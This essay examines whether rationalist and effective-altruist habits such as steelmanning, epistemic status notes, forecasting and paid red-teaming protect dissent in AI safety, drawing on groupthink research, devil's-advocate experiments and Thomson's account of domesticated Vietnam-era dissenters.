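# Rationalist norms for protecting dissent in AI safety, and whether they counter groupthink

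## Groupthink and the norms meant to prevent it

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Much of it developed outside universities, in two overlapping movements. The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a discussion site that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for essays on how to reason better. Effective altruism began at about the same time among philosophers and donors who wanted to use evidence to find where money and careers do the most good. Yudkowsky had long argued that machines smarter than people could be a mortal danger, and over the following decade many effective altruists came to agree.

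According to *Building the field of AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, only a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI as late as 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, put large sums into the area through the FTX Future Fund. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt and that the community carried on.

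Both movements prize careful reasoning. Even *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay complaining that the field neglects people who build organisations, grants that its culture rewards epistemic rigour. Members also worry, often in public, that a close community of like-minded people will convince itself of something false, and they have adopted habits to prevent this. Before answering a view they reject, they try to build the strongest version of it, which they call steelmanning. The ideological Turing test is stricter and requires stating the view so well that its holders take the speaker for one of their own. Writers begin posts with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident they are and why. They try to keep track of their independent impression, which is what they would believe from their own evidence before adjusting for anyone else's opinion. People who disagree look for a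 crux, a belief that would change their view of the disputed question if they changed their mind about it. Members bet, or record probability forecasts and score them later. Funders pay for criticism of their own beliefs and plans through contests, prizes and commissioned "red-teaming".

### Janis's model

These habits are meant to prevent what is usually called groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971. Janis studied American policy disasters, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor. He compared them with two decisions he thought government groups had made well, the Marshall Plan and the naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that capable people in a close group can want agreement so badly that they stop evaluating the alternatives.

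The full model is a causal chain, and Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in it. The chain begins with cohesion, which Janis held to be necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. To this he added four structural faults:

- insulation, when a group hears little from outsiders;
- partial leadership, when the leader announces a preference early and pushes it;
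- the lack of a methodical procedure, that is, of a fixed rule for searching out and weighing alternatives;
- homogeneity of members' backgrounds and ideology.

Stress makes groupthink worse, particularly when the group faces an outside threat and has little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. A temporary drop in the group's self-esteem also makes it worse, whether the cause is a recent failure, a task that seems too hard, or a choice in which every option has a moral problem.

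Under these conditions, Janis thought, members start to seek agreement for its own sake and show eight symptoms. They feel invulnerable and morally in the right, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They censor themselves, take silence for unanimity and pressure anyone who objects, while self-appointed "mindguards" keep bad news from the group. The decision then suffers because the group considers few options, doesn't examine their risks closely and makes no contingency plan.

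Janis's model applies only partly to a movement. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, stresses that Janis wanted to see practically all the symptoms before applying the label, and that he had in mind "hot" decisions, made under severe threat and often against the clock. A forum with thousands of readers is far from that setting, though a funder's board or the leadership of an AI company comes closer. The structural faults Janis identified apply more widely than the rest of his model, because one can look for them in a community of any size. For instance, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers building their own intellectual ecosystem apart from academia, which is close to what Janis called insulation, although insulation is only one condition and far from the whole syndrome.

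Janis offered nine remedies. Leaders should invite criticism and withhold their own preferences at the start. Several groups should work on the same question under different leaders, and a single group should sometimes split up and then compare conclusions. Members should discuss the issue with trusted people outside the group, outside experts should challenge the core members, and every meeting should have a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured plan. If there is a rival, the group should spend time on the rival's warning signals and possible intentions. Finally, it should hold a "second-chance" meeting before committing itself. The rationalist habits clearly resemble these remedies, but a large difference is that Janis relied heavily on the leader, and a web forum has no chair who could withhold an opinion.

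### How the model fared in tests

The theory of groupthink became famous much faster than researchers tested it. In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) found only eleven laboratory studies and a larger number of historical case analyses to review.

Of Janis's proposed conditions for groupthink, cohesion fared worst in tests, although he had thought it the most important. In a 1977 experiment, it made no difference whether the teams working on a school personnel problem were friends or strangers. In a 1985 experiment, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, perhaps because people argue more freely with colleagues whose goodwill they can count on. A meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions, with a hint that cohesion does harm in large groups whose bond is personal liking.

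The effect of leadership had much stronger experimental support. The 1977 experiment also compared leaders trained to press for their own solution with leaders trained to stay open. Groups with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Three other experiments supported this finding, and a fifth had mixed results.

The evidence on procedure is thinner. In one study, Esser and a colleague found no effect in their first analysis. When they re-sorted the groups by members' own reports of cohesion, they found that close groups without a decision procedure disagreed least and made the worst decisions. That result deserves some suspicion because it appeared only in the second analysis, but other work also suggests that procedure matters. The jury in the drug trial of the carmaker John DeLorean met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms,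 and the researchers who studied it credited its methodical way of working. A statistical analysis of ten historical cases found that agreement-seeking was strongly associated with structural and procedural faults, and only weakly with cohesion or stress.

Hindsight is a problem for the case studies. Esser and a co-author coded 88 statements from the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and found twice as many signs of groupthink as signs against it. The ratio rose during the last day before launch. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, objected that this rise could occur in any group as it converges on a decision, and the study had no comparison group to rule that out.

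The most ambitious experiment came in 2000, when Won-Woo Park had 64 four-person teams role-play a decision and tested 23 of the model's predictions. The results supported two predictions, but Aldag points out that seven were significantly in the opposite direction. Aldag thinks the idea has lasted mainly because it makes a good story. Esser had earlier been less critical, saying it was too soon to judge. The complete syndrome does look poorly supported, but experiments on student teams with nothing at stake can't settle what happens in a cabinet room. The part about leaders and procedures has the best support, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a group by giving it better habits. The remedies have had less scrutiny than the model, and in 2011 Rose was still asking researchers to test them.

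### Two reasons to go along

People stop disagreeing for at least two reasons, which Janis's model doesn't distinguish. One is informational. If ten thoughtful colleagues believe something, they may well know something you don't, so moving towards their view is often sensible. The other is reputational, because people who disagree can lose friends, standing or a job.

Clark McCauley's rereading of Janis's cases, which Esser summarises, is the closest match to this distinction in the groupthink literature. McCauley separated compliance, where people agree in public without being persuaded, from internalization, where they come to believe. He classed the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam as compliance and four other bad decisions as internalization. The match is rough because his categories describe outcomes, not causes. Compliance suggests reputational pressure, but a sincere belief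 could have come from either cause.

The two also reinforce each other. If every doubter keeps quiet for fear of standing alone, a newcomer sees only agreement and reasonably counts it as evidence. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A group can also go wrong without fear, if people copy early opinions and never share their own evidence (an information cascade). Even sharing evidence honestly carries some risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) describes network models by Kevin Zollman in which scientists who all hear from one another sometimes settle permanently on the wrong hypothesis, while scientists who hear only from two neighbours take longer but are more often right, because an unpopular idea has time to gather support. Other modellers have since shown that the effect nearly vanishes with more scientists or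 a bigger gap between the hypotheses, so the warning applies only to some communities.

The rationalist practices divide unevenly between the two routes.

| Practice | Main route | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic status | Informational | Readers can tell a guess from a finding and lean on it less |
| Independent impressions | Informational | Each person's own evidence comes out before deference hides it |
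| Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test | Informational | The group hears a good case for a view that nobody present holds |
| Looking for cruxes | Informational | Two people learn which belief actually divides them |
| Bets and scored forecasts | Both | Events decide who was right, and a good record gives a dissenter standing |
| Contests, prizes and red-teaming | Reputational | Criticism earns money and credit |

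Most of the norms in the table address informational problems. A better way of labelling uncertainty, for example, does little to help someone who keeps quiet because a future grant may depend on it.

Two experiments in Esser's review bear on the reputational side. In the first, from 1991, people played prison administrators dealing with a riot. Those who knew they would have to account for their decisions, especially as individuals, found it harder to agree and took fewer risks. A follow-up experiment the next year found similar effects in groups of men but not in groups of women. One would hope that a public forecasting record had roughly the effects seen in 1991. In the other experiment, groups were told that a poor performance would end up on a training video, and they made better decisions when they had a ready-made excuse for failing. An epistemic status of "speculative" may give a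 nervous writer such an excuse, though nobody has shown that it does.

### Voice, engagement and uptake

The philosopher Helen Longino gave the standard account of what makes criticism effective in science. Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, argues that data alone never determine which theory is right, because what they are evidence for depends on background assumptions. In her view, only critics with different assumptions can keep those in check, and their criticism is effective only if the community has four things: public forums for criticism; uptake, meaning that beliefs change over time in response to critics and the community does more than tolerate them; public standards that critics can appeal to; and equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement doesn't come from power or from shutting people out. This last condition does not give everyone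 an equal say on every subject regardless of training.

Three simpler checks follow from this and apply to any practice in the table. The first is voice, or whether people who disagree say so where it counts. The second is engagement, or whether anyone answers them on the merits. The third is uptake, or whether beliefs or decisions change when the dissenter is right. Longino's own notion of uptake covers the last two together. Lee and Schunn, for example, read it as including new data and arguments offered in reply as well as changed beliefs. Separating them is useful because a funder can reply to every critic politely and at length and then make the same grants as before.

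Researchers can openly discuss the weaknesses of their work without anyone else checking it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave in line with human values. Nine discussed their own limitations or remaining risks in some depth. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the true rate of outside checking could be as high as 28 percent, but it still seems much less common than discussing limitations.

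Uptake is the easiest check to get wrong, because a change of mind is not in itself a success. Suppose a group receives ten objections and three are sound. Accepting all ten would introduce seven mistakes, more than the three it would keep by rejecting them all. Judged by changes of mind, though, a group that accepted everything would look more open. The group should answer mistaken objections and then reject them. John Stuart Mill thought even this does some good, because people who have had to defend a true belief know better why they hold it. Critics also have a duty to respond to criticism, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Longino, a perspective can lose its equal standing if its holders refuse.

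A failed prediction or a corrected calculation can show who was right in a dispute, but many disputes in AI safety are about events that haven't happened and might never happen. Longino's public standards help only partly, because they require a community to listen only to criticism that bears on its goals. A critic who thinks the goals themselves are mistaken may find that the objection doesn't count by the group's standards.

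### How the same practices build a shared outlook

Newcomers also learn from forums, forecasts and prizes what the community cares about and how it argues. Ahmed and colleagues contend that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the far future) and people who study existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They trace it through four areas: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their opening example is a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings on safety papers posted to those forums.

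A practice could test beliefs and bind people together at the same time. Anyone who forecasts when human-level AI will arrive has already accepted that the phrase refers to something definite enough to date. The sponsor of a prize for criticism chooses both the question and the judges. Regular readers of a forum pick up its vocabulary, and after a while objections phrased in other terms sound confused to them. Ahmed and colleagues mostly described one community and not its neighbours, so their study doesn't show whether AI safety is more closed than, say, economics, which also trains newcomers to see the world in a certain way.

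Someone shared the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where the post drew three comments. One reader found the text hard to follow and couldn't identify the main takeaway, the person who had posted it replied that it was somebody else's paper, and the third comment was about formatting. Nobody addressed the argument. By the checks above, the critique had voice there but no engagement, though three comments are very little evidence and an abstract may not have given readers much to answer.

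## What experiments show about appointed dissenters

Janis wanted a devil's advocate at every meeting. Groupthink researchers seldom tested that advice, but management researchers were studying organised disagreement before he published his theory. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) traces this work to a 1969 paper by Richard Mason and counts 52 studies since. Psychologists later asked whether it matters if dissenters believe what they are saying.

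Several rationalist habits depend on whether contrived dissent works. Contrived dissent is disagreement that someone produces by assignment or as an exercise, while authentic dissent comes from a person who holds the dissenting view. Steelmanning, for instance, is contrived because it asks people to argue for a view they reject.

### How the two main techniques work

The original devil's advocate was a Catholic official who, from 1587, argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. In a modern organisation, a group or its planner sets out a proposal and the reasons for it. One member then looks for weak assumptions, missing evidence and ways the proposal could fail, without having to suggest a better one. The group answers the objections and then keeps, revises or drops the plan.

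Dialectical inquiry, the technique in Mason's paper, adds a rival plan. Someone lists the assumptions behind the favoured proposal, then builds a second proposal on contrary assumptions that are also consistent with the facts. Advocates of the two plans debate in front of the decision-makers, who work out which assumptions they still believe before they choose a plan or write a new one. The debate should show managers what they had been taking for granted. It also gives them an alternative plan, which a devil's advocate need not provide.

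It isn't clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Fjermestad finds that dialectical inquiry does better in case studies of real organisations, while devil's advocacy does better in experiments. The experimental groups were mostly students and had no manager in charge, which may explain some of the difference. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups in which devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but groups took longer to produce their plans.

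### Appointed critics compared with no critics

Appointed critics do well when the alternative is no critic. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise report that both techniques had outperformed the "expert" approach, in which a group receives a recommendation and nobody is assigned to challenge it.

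Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocacy on a harder problem, where each member held a different clue to the best choice. Groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction (affective conflict). The researchers worried that this friction would make decisions harder to carry out. They recommend the technique only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking, though those teams presumably need it least.

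Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, point out that appointing a dissenter imposes a structure on the discussion as well as introducing disagreement. That structure might account for the whole advantage over groups with no critic. A group with a devil's advocate has to go through the plan and reply to objections before it decides, and some other fixed routine might do as much good. This would fit the evidence from groupthink research that a methodical procedure helps.

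### The same words from a believer and a role-player

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before testing them. In *How to Make the Best Decisions*, published in Spirituality & Health, she describes two experiments that kept the arguments the same and varied only whether the dissenter seemed to believe them.

In her first experiment, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They chose an award for pain and suffering from eight ranges, which rose in steps of $75,000. Nemeth knew from earlier trials that people would start low, and everyone's first choice was below $150,000. A program wrote the messages that seemed to come from the others. Some participants saw three people agree with them. Others saw two agree and one argue for a high award, either as a sincere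 opinion or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the advocate made identical arguments.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they weighed both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of the position they already held. Nemeth concludes that they were convincing themselves they had been right all along. This is the most damaging result for role-play, since a devil's advocate is meant to make people question their position. But she reports a contrast with sincere dissent, so it remains unclear whether an advocate makes people more one-sided than hearing no objection would.

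*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether the problem was simply doubt about what the advocate really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, and the dissenter was an accomplice typing from a script. In one version she just disagreed. In the other three, the experimenter had asked her to be the devil's advocate, and the rest of the group either knew that she believed her arguments, knew that she privately disagreed with them, or didn't know her view. Afterwards the participants suggested as many solutions as they could.

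People who had faced the authentic dissenter suggested more solutions than those who had faced an advocate, and more creative ones on a measure that combined number and quality. Results didn't differ among the three kinds of advocate, though almost everyone had expected the advocate's real opinion to matter. The difference between the authentic dissenter and the advocate who believed her own arguments is surprising because both had the same belief and typed the same words, and the group knew it. They differed only in that an experimenter had asked the advocate to argue her position.

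Nemeth's explanation is that listeners stop treating the exchange as a real argument because nobody can persuade a person who is playing a part to change position. If she is right, an audience may discount even sincere critics when it knows that someone asked them to object. The evidence is limited, though, because participants couldn't see or hear the dissenter, and a scripted accomplice couldn't respond to what they wrote. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that reading a contrary opinion alone differs from debating it in a group, and that more creative solutions aren't necessarily better.

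### Groups whose members start out disagreeing

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied live discussions of a question with a correct answer. They analysed 135 groups of three students. Each group acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a job as a long-distance pilot. In most groups, the researchers had distributed the facts so that each member's own information favoured a wrong candidate, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile.

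| | Candidate C, the best choice | Candidates A, B and D, each |
|---|---|---|
| What one member read | 3 good points, 3 bad | 4 good points, 2 bad |
| What the three members knew together | 7 good points, 3 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |

All three members had read the same good points about A, B and D and the same bad points about C. Most of the facts in C's favour were split among them, so the group could find the right answer only by pooling what its members knew. Groups are poor at this for two reasons. Members tend to compare first preferences and settle on one before much discussion. When they do discuss the facts, they focus on those that everyone knows or that support the options they already prefer.

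The researchers first asked each participant which candidate they preferred, then used the answers to form groups. When all three members favoured the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups chose correctly. When members disagreed but all favoured wrong candidates, 12 of 46 groups chose correctly. When members disagreed and one of them favoured the right candidate, 26 of 42 did. All 19 groups whose members had the full information from the start chose correctly.

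The middle result is the interesting one because nobody in those groups initially favored the right candidate. The groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the like-minded ones, and mentioned 71 percent of the available facts instead of 54 percent. In doing so, they found reasons to choose a candidate nobody had wanted. Whether one member stood alone or all three disagreed made no difference to accuracy.

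The gap between 2 in 28 and 12 in 46 is only just statistically significant, and earlier studies were less encouraging. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus intended some groups to split into two camps and others to agree. The groups meant to split found the best answer 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the groups meant to agree. Later researchers calculated that members' actual preferences had matched this plan in at most 15 of 57 groups, so the experiment was a weak test. In a 2002 study of three-person groups, those with a lone dissenter succeeded only 5 percent of the time, compared with half of those in which all three members disagreed. One dissenter may not be enough when the evidence is less clear-cut than it was for the pilots.

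None of the pilot-selection groups had a devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, had already compared real and appointed dissent directly, with 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. They formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed beforehand, and had some groups of each kind use devil's advocacy. They then tested whether each group sought out information that supported its favourite option. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent this bias. Confidence explained part of the effect, presumably because people who disagree are less sure that they already have the answer. The use of working adults makes this experiment more persuasive than another study of students would be.

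Role-play did better in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009). Escalation of commitment is the tendency to continue or increase investment in a losing course of action. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over a series of decisions, and the researchers again varied the members' initial preferences and the use of an advocate. Escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role gave people who already had doubts a reason to keep voicing them. This seems to conflict with Nemeth's finding that assigning the role to a sincere dissenter removed her advantage, though the two experiments measured different things.

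### Why both findings can hold

Schwenk's review and Nemeth's experiments don't contradict each other, because an appointed critic can be better than no critic and worse than one who really disagrees. They also measured different outcomes, with Schwenk looking at the quality of judgements and Nemeth counting thoughts and solutions. A discussion could help someone avoid a bad mistake without giving them any new ideas.

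Nemeth's use of a script isolates the effect of sincerity, but it also prevents advocates from helping in the most obvious way, by finding an objection that nobody had thought of. When a group lacks a crucial fact, it may not matter much who supplies it or why. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, similarly argues that an advocate told to disclose what he or she knows should help a great deal with a hidden profile. The extract does not strongly recommend the technique, however, because it finds the experimental support mixed.

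Role-play, then, probably works best when listeners can check an objection without trusting the person who makes it. For example, an error in a calculation is still an error if the critic was assigned to look for it. Role-play probably works less well when the group has to take a different outlook seriously, because that depends in large part on seeing that an intelligent person actually holds it.

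How much effort the appointed dissenter makes may matter too. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that requires a memo against each stock it has decided to buy. The writer spends several days on the memo and then has to answer questions. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without an actual dissenter, but she gives no figures on whether it has improved the firm's returns.

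### From a small group to a forum

The pilot-selection groups met once. The researchers told them that a correct answer existed and required them to agree on it. LessWrong's readers don't have to agree, and many of their questions have no answer that anyone can look up. They may also have known each other for years and expect to need one another's help or money. Like Janis's model, the experiments apply better to a funder's board, which also makes more of the decisions.

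Fjermestad found too few studies of structured conflict in virtual teams to generalise from meetings to online work. Nemeth's participants communicated entirely in text, as forum users do. But forum readers can question a critic and look up their earlier posts, which gives them much better evidence of sincerity than an experimenter's on-screen message. Contrived dissent could work better on a forum than it did in her laboratory, or worse if the earlier posts show that the critic never believed the criticism.

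Finding authentic dissenters is a practical problem. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues advise organisations to choose members who disagree, but concede that this works only if someone can choose the members and knows their views in advance. A standing board makes many decisions and can't change its membership for each. Finding dissenters is even harder for a movement that people join because they share its concerns, at least on the questions that attracted them.

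Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest two possible substitutes: a leader who invites participation and a norm of critical discussion. The norm is close to what the rationalists are attempting. In a 2001 experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, critical norms improved decisions on hidden profiles. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that the norm worked partly by getting people to voice disagreements they already had. If so, it would help less in a group whose members really agreed.

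### How a procedure becomes a ritual

Even authentic dissenters can end up in a role that makes them harmless. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States expanded its war in Vietnam. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he asked what had happened to the officials who had doubts, and his answer was "the domestication of dissenters".

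Thomson's main example is George Ball, the Undersecretary of State. Ball really did oppose the policy, and Time's *Pentagon Papers* describes him repeatedly warning that it was wrong, including in a memo to President Johnson on 1 July 1965. Once he began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam, and they asked him to speak from time to time. Thomson assumes that this made both Ball and his colleagues feel good, Ball because he had fought for what was right and the others because they had given the case against the war a full hearing. The escalation continued. Johnson is also said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and Thomson admits he enjoyed being his own boss's "favorite dove".

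Ball's position was much like that of Nemeth's sincere advocate. Everyone could know that he meant what he said, but his role still shaped how they took it. He had voice and perhaps some engagement, but little uptake. Thomson was a doubter himself and wrote from memory while the war was still going on, so his account isn't a neutral test. He also allows that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or resigned earlier.

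The government also often assigned its doubters to public relations, because they could talk to sceptical intellectuals. A White House colleague who had doubts about the war spent three quarters of his working days answering critics' letters, softening the language of speeches and meeting delegations of protesters. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

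In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders see them as marks of a properly run organisation. Such a procedure brings legitimacy and money whether or not it works. When it gets in the way of daily work, people keep it on display and do the work separately, without anyone having to conspire. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Managers stop looking closely at results, since that would expose the gap between the procedure and the work. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, and inspection becomes a formality.

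Meyer and Rowan expected this mostly where results are hard to judge, as in schools, research units and government agencies. AI safety work is an extreme case, because success would mean a catastrophe didn't happen. They weren't writing about dissent, but their argument also applies to it. In a community that admires openness to criticism, a funder gains respect by inviting critics, whether or not anyone acts on what they say. The people involved may be sincere. Meyer and Rowan denied that such arrangements were fraudulent and thought the shared good faith might even get people to work harder.

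A dissent procedure is a ritual, in the sense used here, if people carry it out and display it but it has no route to beliefs or decisions. Thomson's case and Meyer and Rowan's theory suggest several signs to look for:

- **No route to a decision.** Nobody can name the person who has to consider the objections, or a decision that is still open when they arrive.
- **A fixed slot.** The same people object at the expected moments, and their colleagues know beforehand what they will say.
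- **Counting activity.** The organisers report how many people took part or how much they paid out, and don't report what they changed. Meyer and Rowan's comparison is with hospitals that keep track of treatments and try to ignore cure rates.
- **Thanks in place of an answer.** Critics receive praise for their courage or thoughtfulness, but nobody replies to the argument.
- **Use as a shield.** The organisation points to its critics, or to its procedure for hearing them, when outsiders complain.
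- **No follow-up.** Nobody goes back later to find out which objections were right.

A rejected objection is not on the list because, from outside, a group that listens properly and rejects a bad argument can look just like one that was never going to listen. The Catholic Church abolished the office of devil's advocate in 1983, but when it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited Christopher Hitchens, one of her fiercest critics, to argue against her. It heard him and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he improved the Church's scrutiny of the evidence anyway. The most useful signs are that objections have no route to a decision and get no follow-up, because an observer can check both without knowing who was right.

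## Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

The Catholic Church could invite Hitchens because he was famous, willing and easy to find. A group that wants to hear the case against its beliefs often has no such critic to ask, so its members, who already agree with one another, have to make the case themselves. Rationalists do this by steelmanning, though some of their most prominent writers now advise against it.

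### From charity to the steelman

Philosophers have long taught a principle of charity for working out what a person meant. When someone's words allow several readings, the listener should prefer one on which the speaker is being reasonable. Neil Wilson named the principle in 1959, and W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson later built theories of translation around it.

Rapoport's rules turn this into a procedure for debate. Around 1960 the game theorist Anatol Rapoport advised people to state an opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction before arguing against it. In 2013 the philosopher Daniel Dennett expanded this into four rules, based on his memory of letters he and Rapoport had exchanged. A critic should first restate the opponent's view so well that the opponent is grateful for the wording, then list any points of agreement, then mention anything learned from the opponent, and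 only then object.

As Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, points out, people sometimes confuse these rules with steelmanning, but they ask only for a fair restatement and not for an improvement. The rationalist idea goes further. In 2008 the blogger Steven Kaas wrote that "if you're interested in producing truth, you will fix your opponents' arguments for them". The name came later. In practice, steelmanning means roughly the following:

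1. State the opposing conclusion and the argument people give for it.
2. Look for faults in the argument, such as a factual error or a missing step.
3. Repair them, using better evidence or different premises where necessary.
4. Test your own view against the repaired argument, and change your view if the argument succeeds.
5. Tell readers which parts you added.

Steelmanning should help a minority view when nobody present can defend it well. People who find the case for AI risk unconvincing at first seldom stay to study it, so the community mostly hears objections from people who don't know its arguments. Its members could easily conclude that no better objections exist. Steelmanning gets the sceptical view heard anyway, with little risk to the speaker, because everyone knows the speaker doesn't hold it.

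Rapoport and Dennett also expected a fair restatement to make the critic more persuasive. Younis tested part of this by having 200 people read six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speakers who misrepresented their opponent scored nearly 0.4 points lower for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. Speakers who restated the opponent accurately did no better than those who skipped the restatement. However, other readers had rated the accuracy of these restatements at only 4.9 out of 7, so the restatements probably fell short of what Dennett had in mind. The experiment also measured the reaction of onlookers rather than the opponent.

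### One sceptical view in three versions

Some people argue that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A straw version of their argument is that AI is only a computer program, so someone can always unplug it. Believers in the risk can readily answer that a capable system could hide its intentions until unplugging it was no longer possible.

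A believer who wanted to be fair might build this steelman:

> A superintelligent AI could kill everyone if it had the wrong goals, but its goals will probably be close enough to ours. Language models already learn a great deal about human values from text. Capabilities will grow gradually, so researchers can find failures in weaker systems and fix them before they matter. AI will also do much of the safety research. The chance of catastrophe is therefore closer to 5 percent than to 50.

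Some people hold this argument, and it is respectable, but it differs a good deal from the one the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), one of the best-known sceptical essays. They think talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People and institutions decide how much power to give an AI system, and they have reasons to give it slowly. A system would have to perform reliably on minor decisions long before anyone trusted it with important ones, and a system that took instructions disastrously literally would fail at the minor ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity, which also work against human attackers. They oppose trying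 to keep powerful AI in a few hands, and have argued elsewhere that nobody can estimate the probability of such a catastrophe well enough to guide policy.

The steelman changed the subject from how society hands out power to whether alignment research will succeed. It took superintelligence for granted and added a probability of the kind the two sceptics distrust. Someone who accepts the steelman would continue alignment research, perhaps with less urgency, while someone who accepts the essay would shift effort to ordinary security and resist some of the policies that believers favour. A believer could refute the steelman by showing that alignment is very hard, but that would leave most of the essay unanswered. The steelman also gives readers no reason to raise the obvious reply to the essay, that competing companies may hand over power faster than is prudent.

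### What the repair removes

The example is invented on one side, and a more careful believer might have done better. There is still a general reason to expect this kind of drift:

1. To repair an argument, the steelmanner replaces premises that seem false with premises that seem plausible.
2. What seems plausible depends on the steelmanner's background assumptions, many of which the rest of the group shares.
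3. The premises that conflict most with those assumptions will seem the least plausible.
4. The steelmanner will therefore tend to replace exactly those premises.
5. Nobody has to ask a real holder of the view whether the new version is still theirs.

If all this holds, the group hears the strongest objection that fits its own assumptions and may mistake it for the strongest objection there is. That would be worse than hearing no objection if it made members more confident. It would also defeat the purpose of criticism for Longino, who wants critics because their background assumptions differ from the group's.

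The first premise is the weakest. Some repairs only correct a figure or supply better evidence, leaving the opponent's assumptions intact. A steelmanner can also keep an implausible premise and ask what would follow if it were true. The fifth premise describes a habit that people could change by sending a draft to a sceptic. The third and fourth are harder to get around, because a premise that contradicts what everyone in the group believes looks much like a mistake that needs fixing.

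In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, the philosophers Aikin and Casey (2014) use the term "iron man fallacy" for wrongly reconstructing an opponent's argument in a stronger form. In 2017 Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, wrote that steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". He was near the centre of the community, so if its members couldn't reconstruct his views, they would presumably find an outsider's harder.

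### Whether to understand the person or improve the argument

Rob Bensinger collected Karnofsky's remark, among others, in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). Bensinger thinks steelmanning is useful for brainstorming but shouldn't be a standard part of arguing. What a person believes is a question of fact, he says, and an improved version of the belief is the wrong answer. If the person has made a mistake, the improvement also makes it harder to notice. He wants people to try to pass each other's ideological Turing test (ITT), by which he means describing the other person's beliefs and reasoning correctly, without having to imitate their jargon.

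He is harsher about charity. People use the word to mean both being friendly and reading someone accurately, and he thinks this encourages them to deceive themselves about how good an argument is. He advises being civil and watching for the urge to caricature opponents, but treating both as separate from working out what opponents believe.

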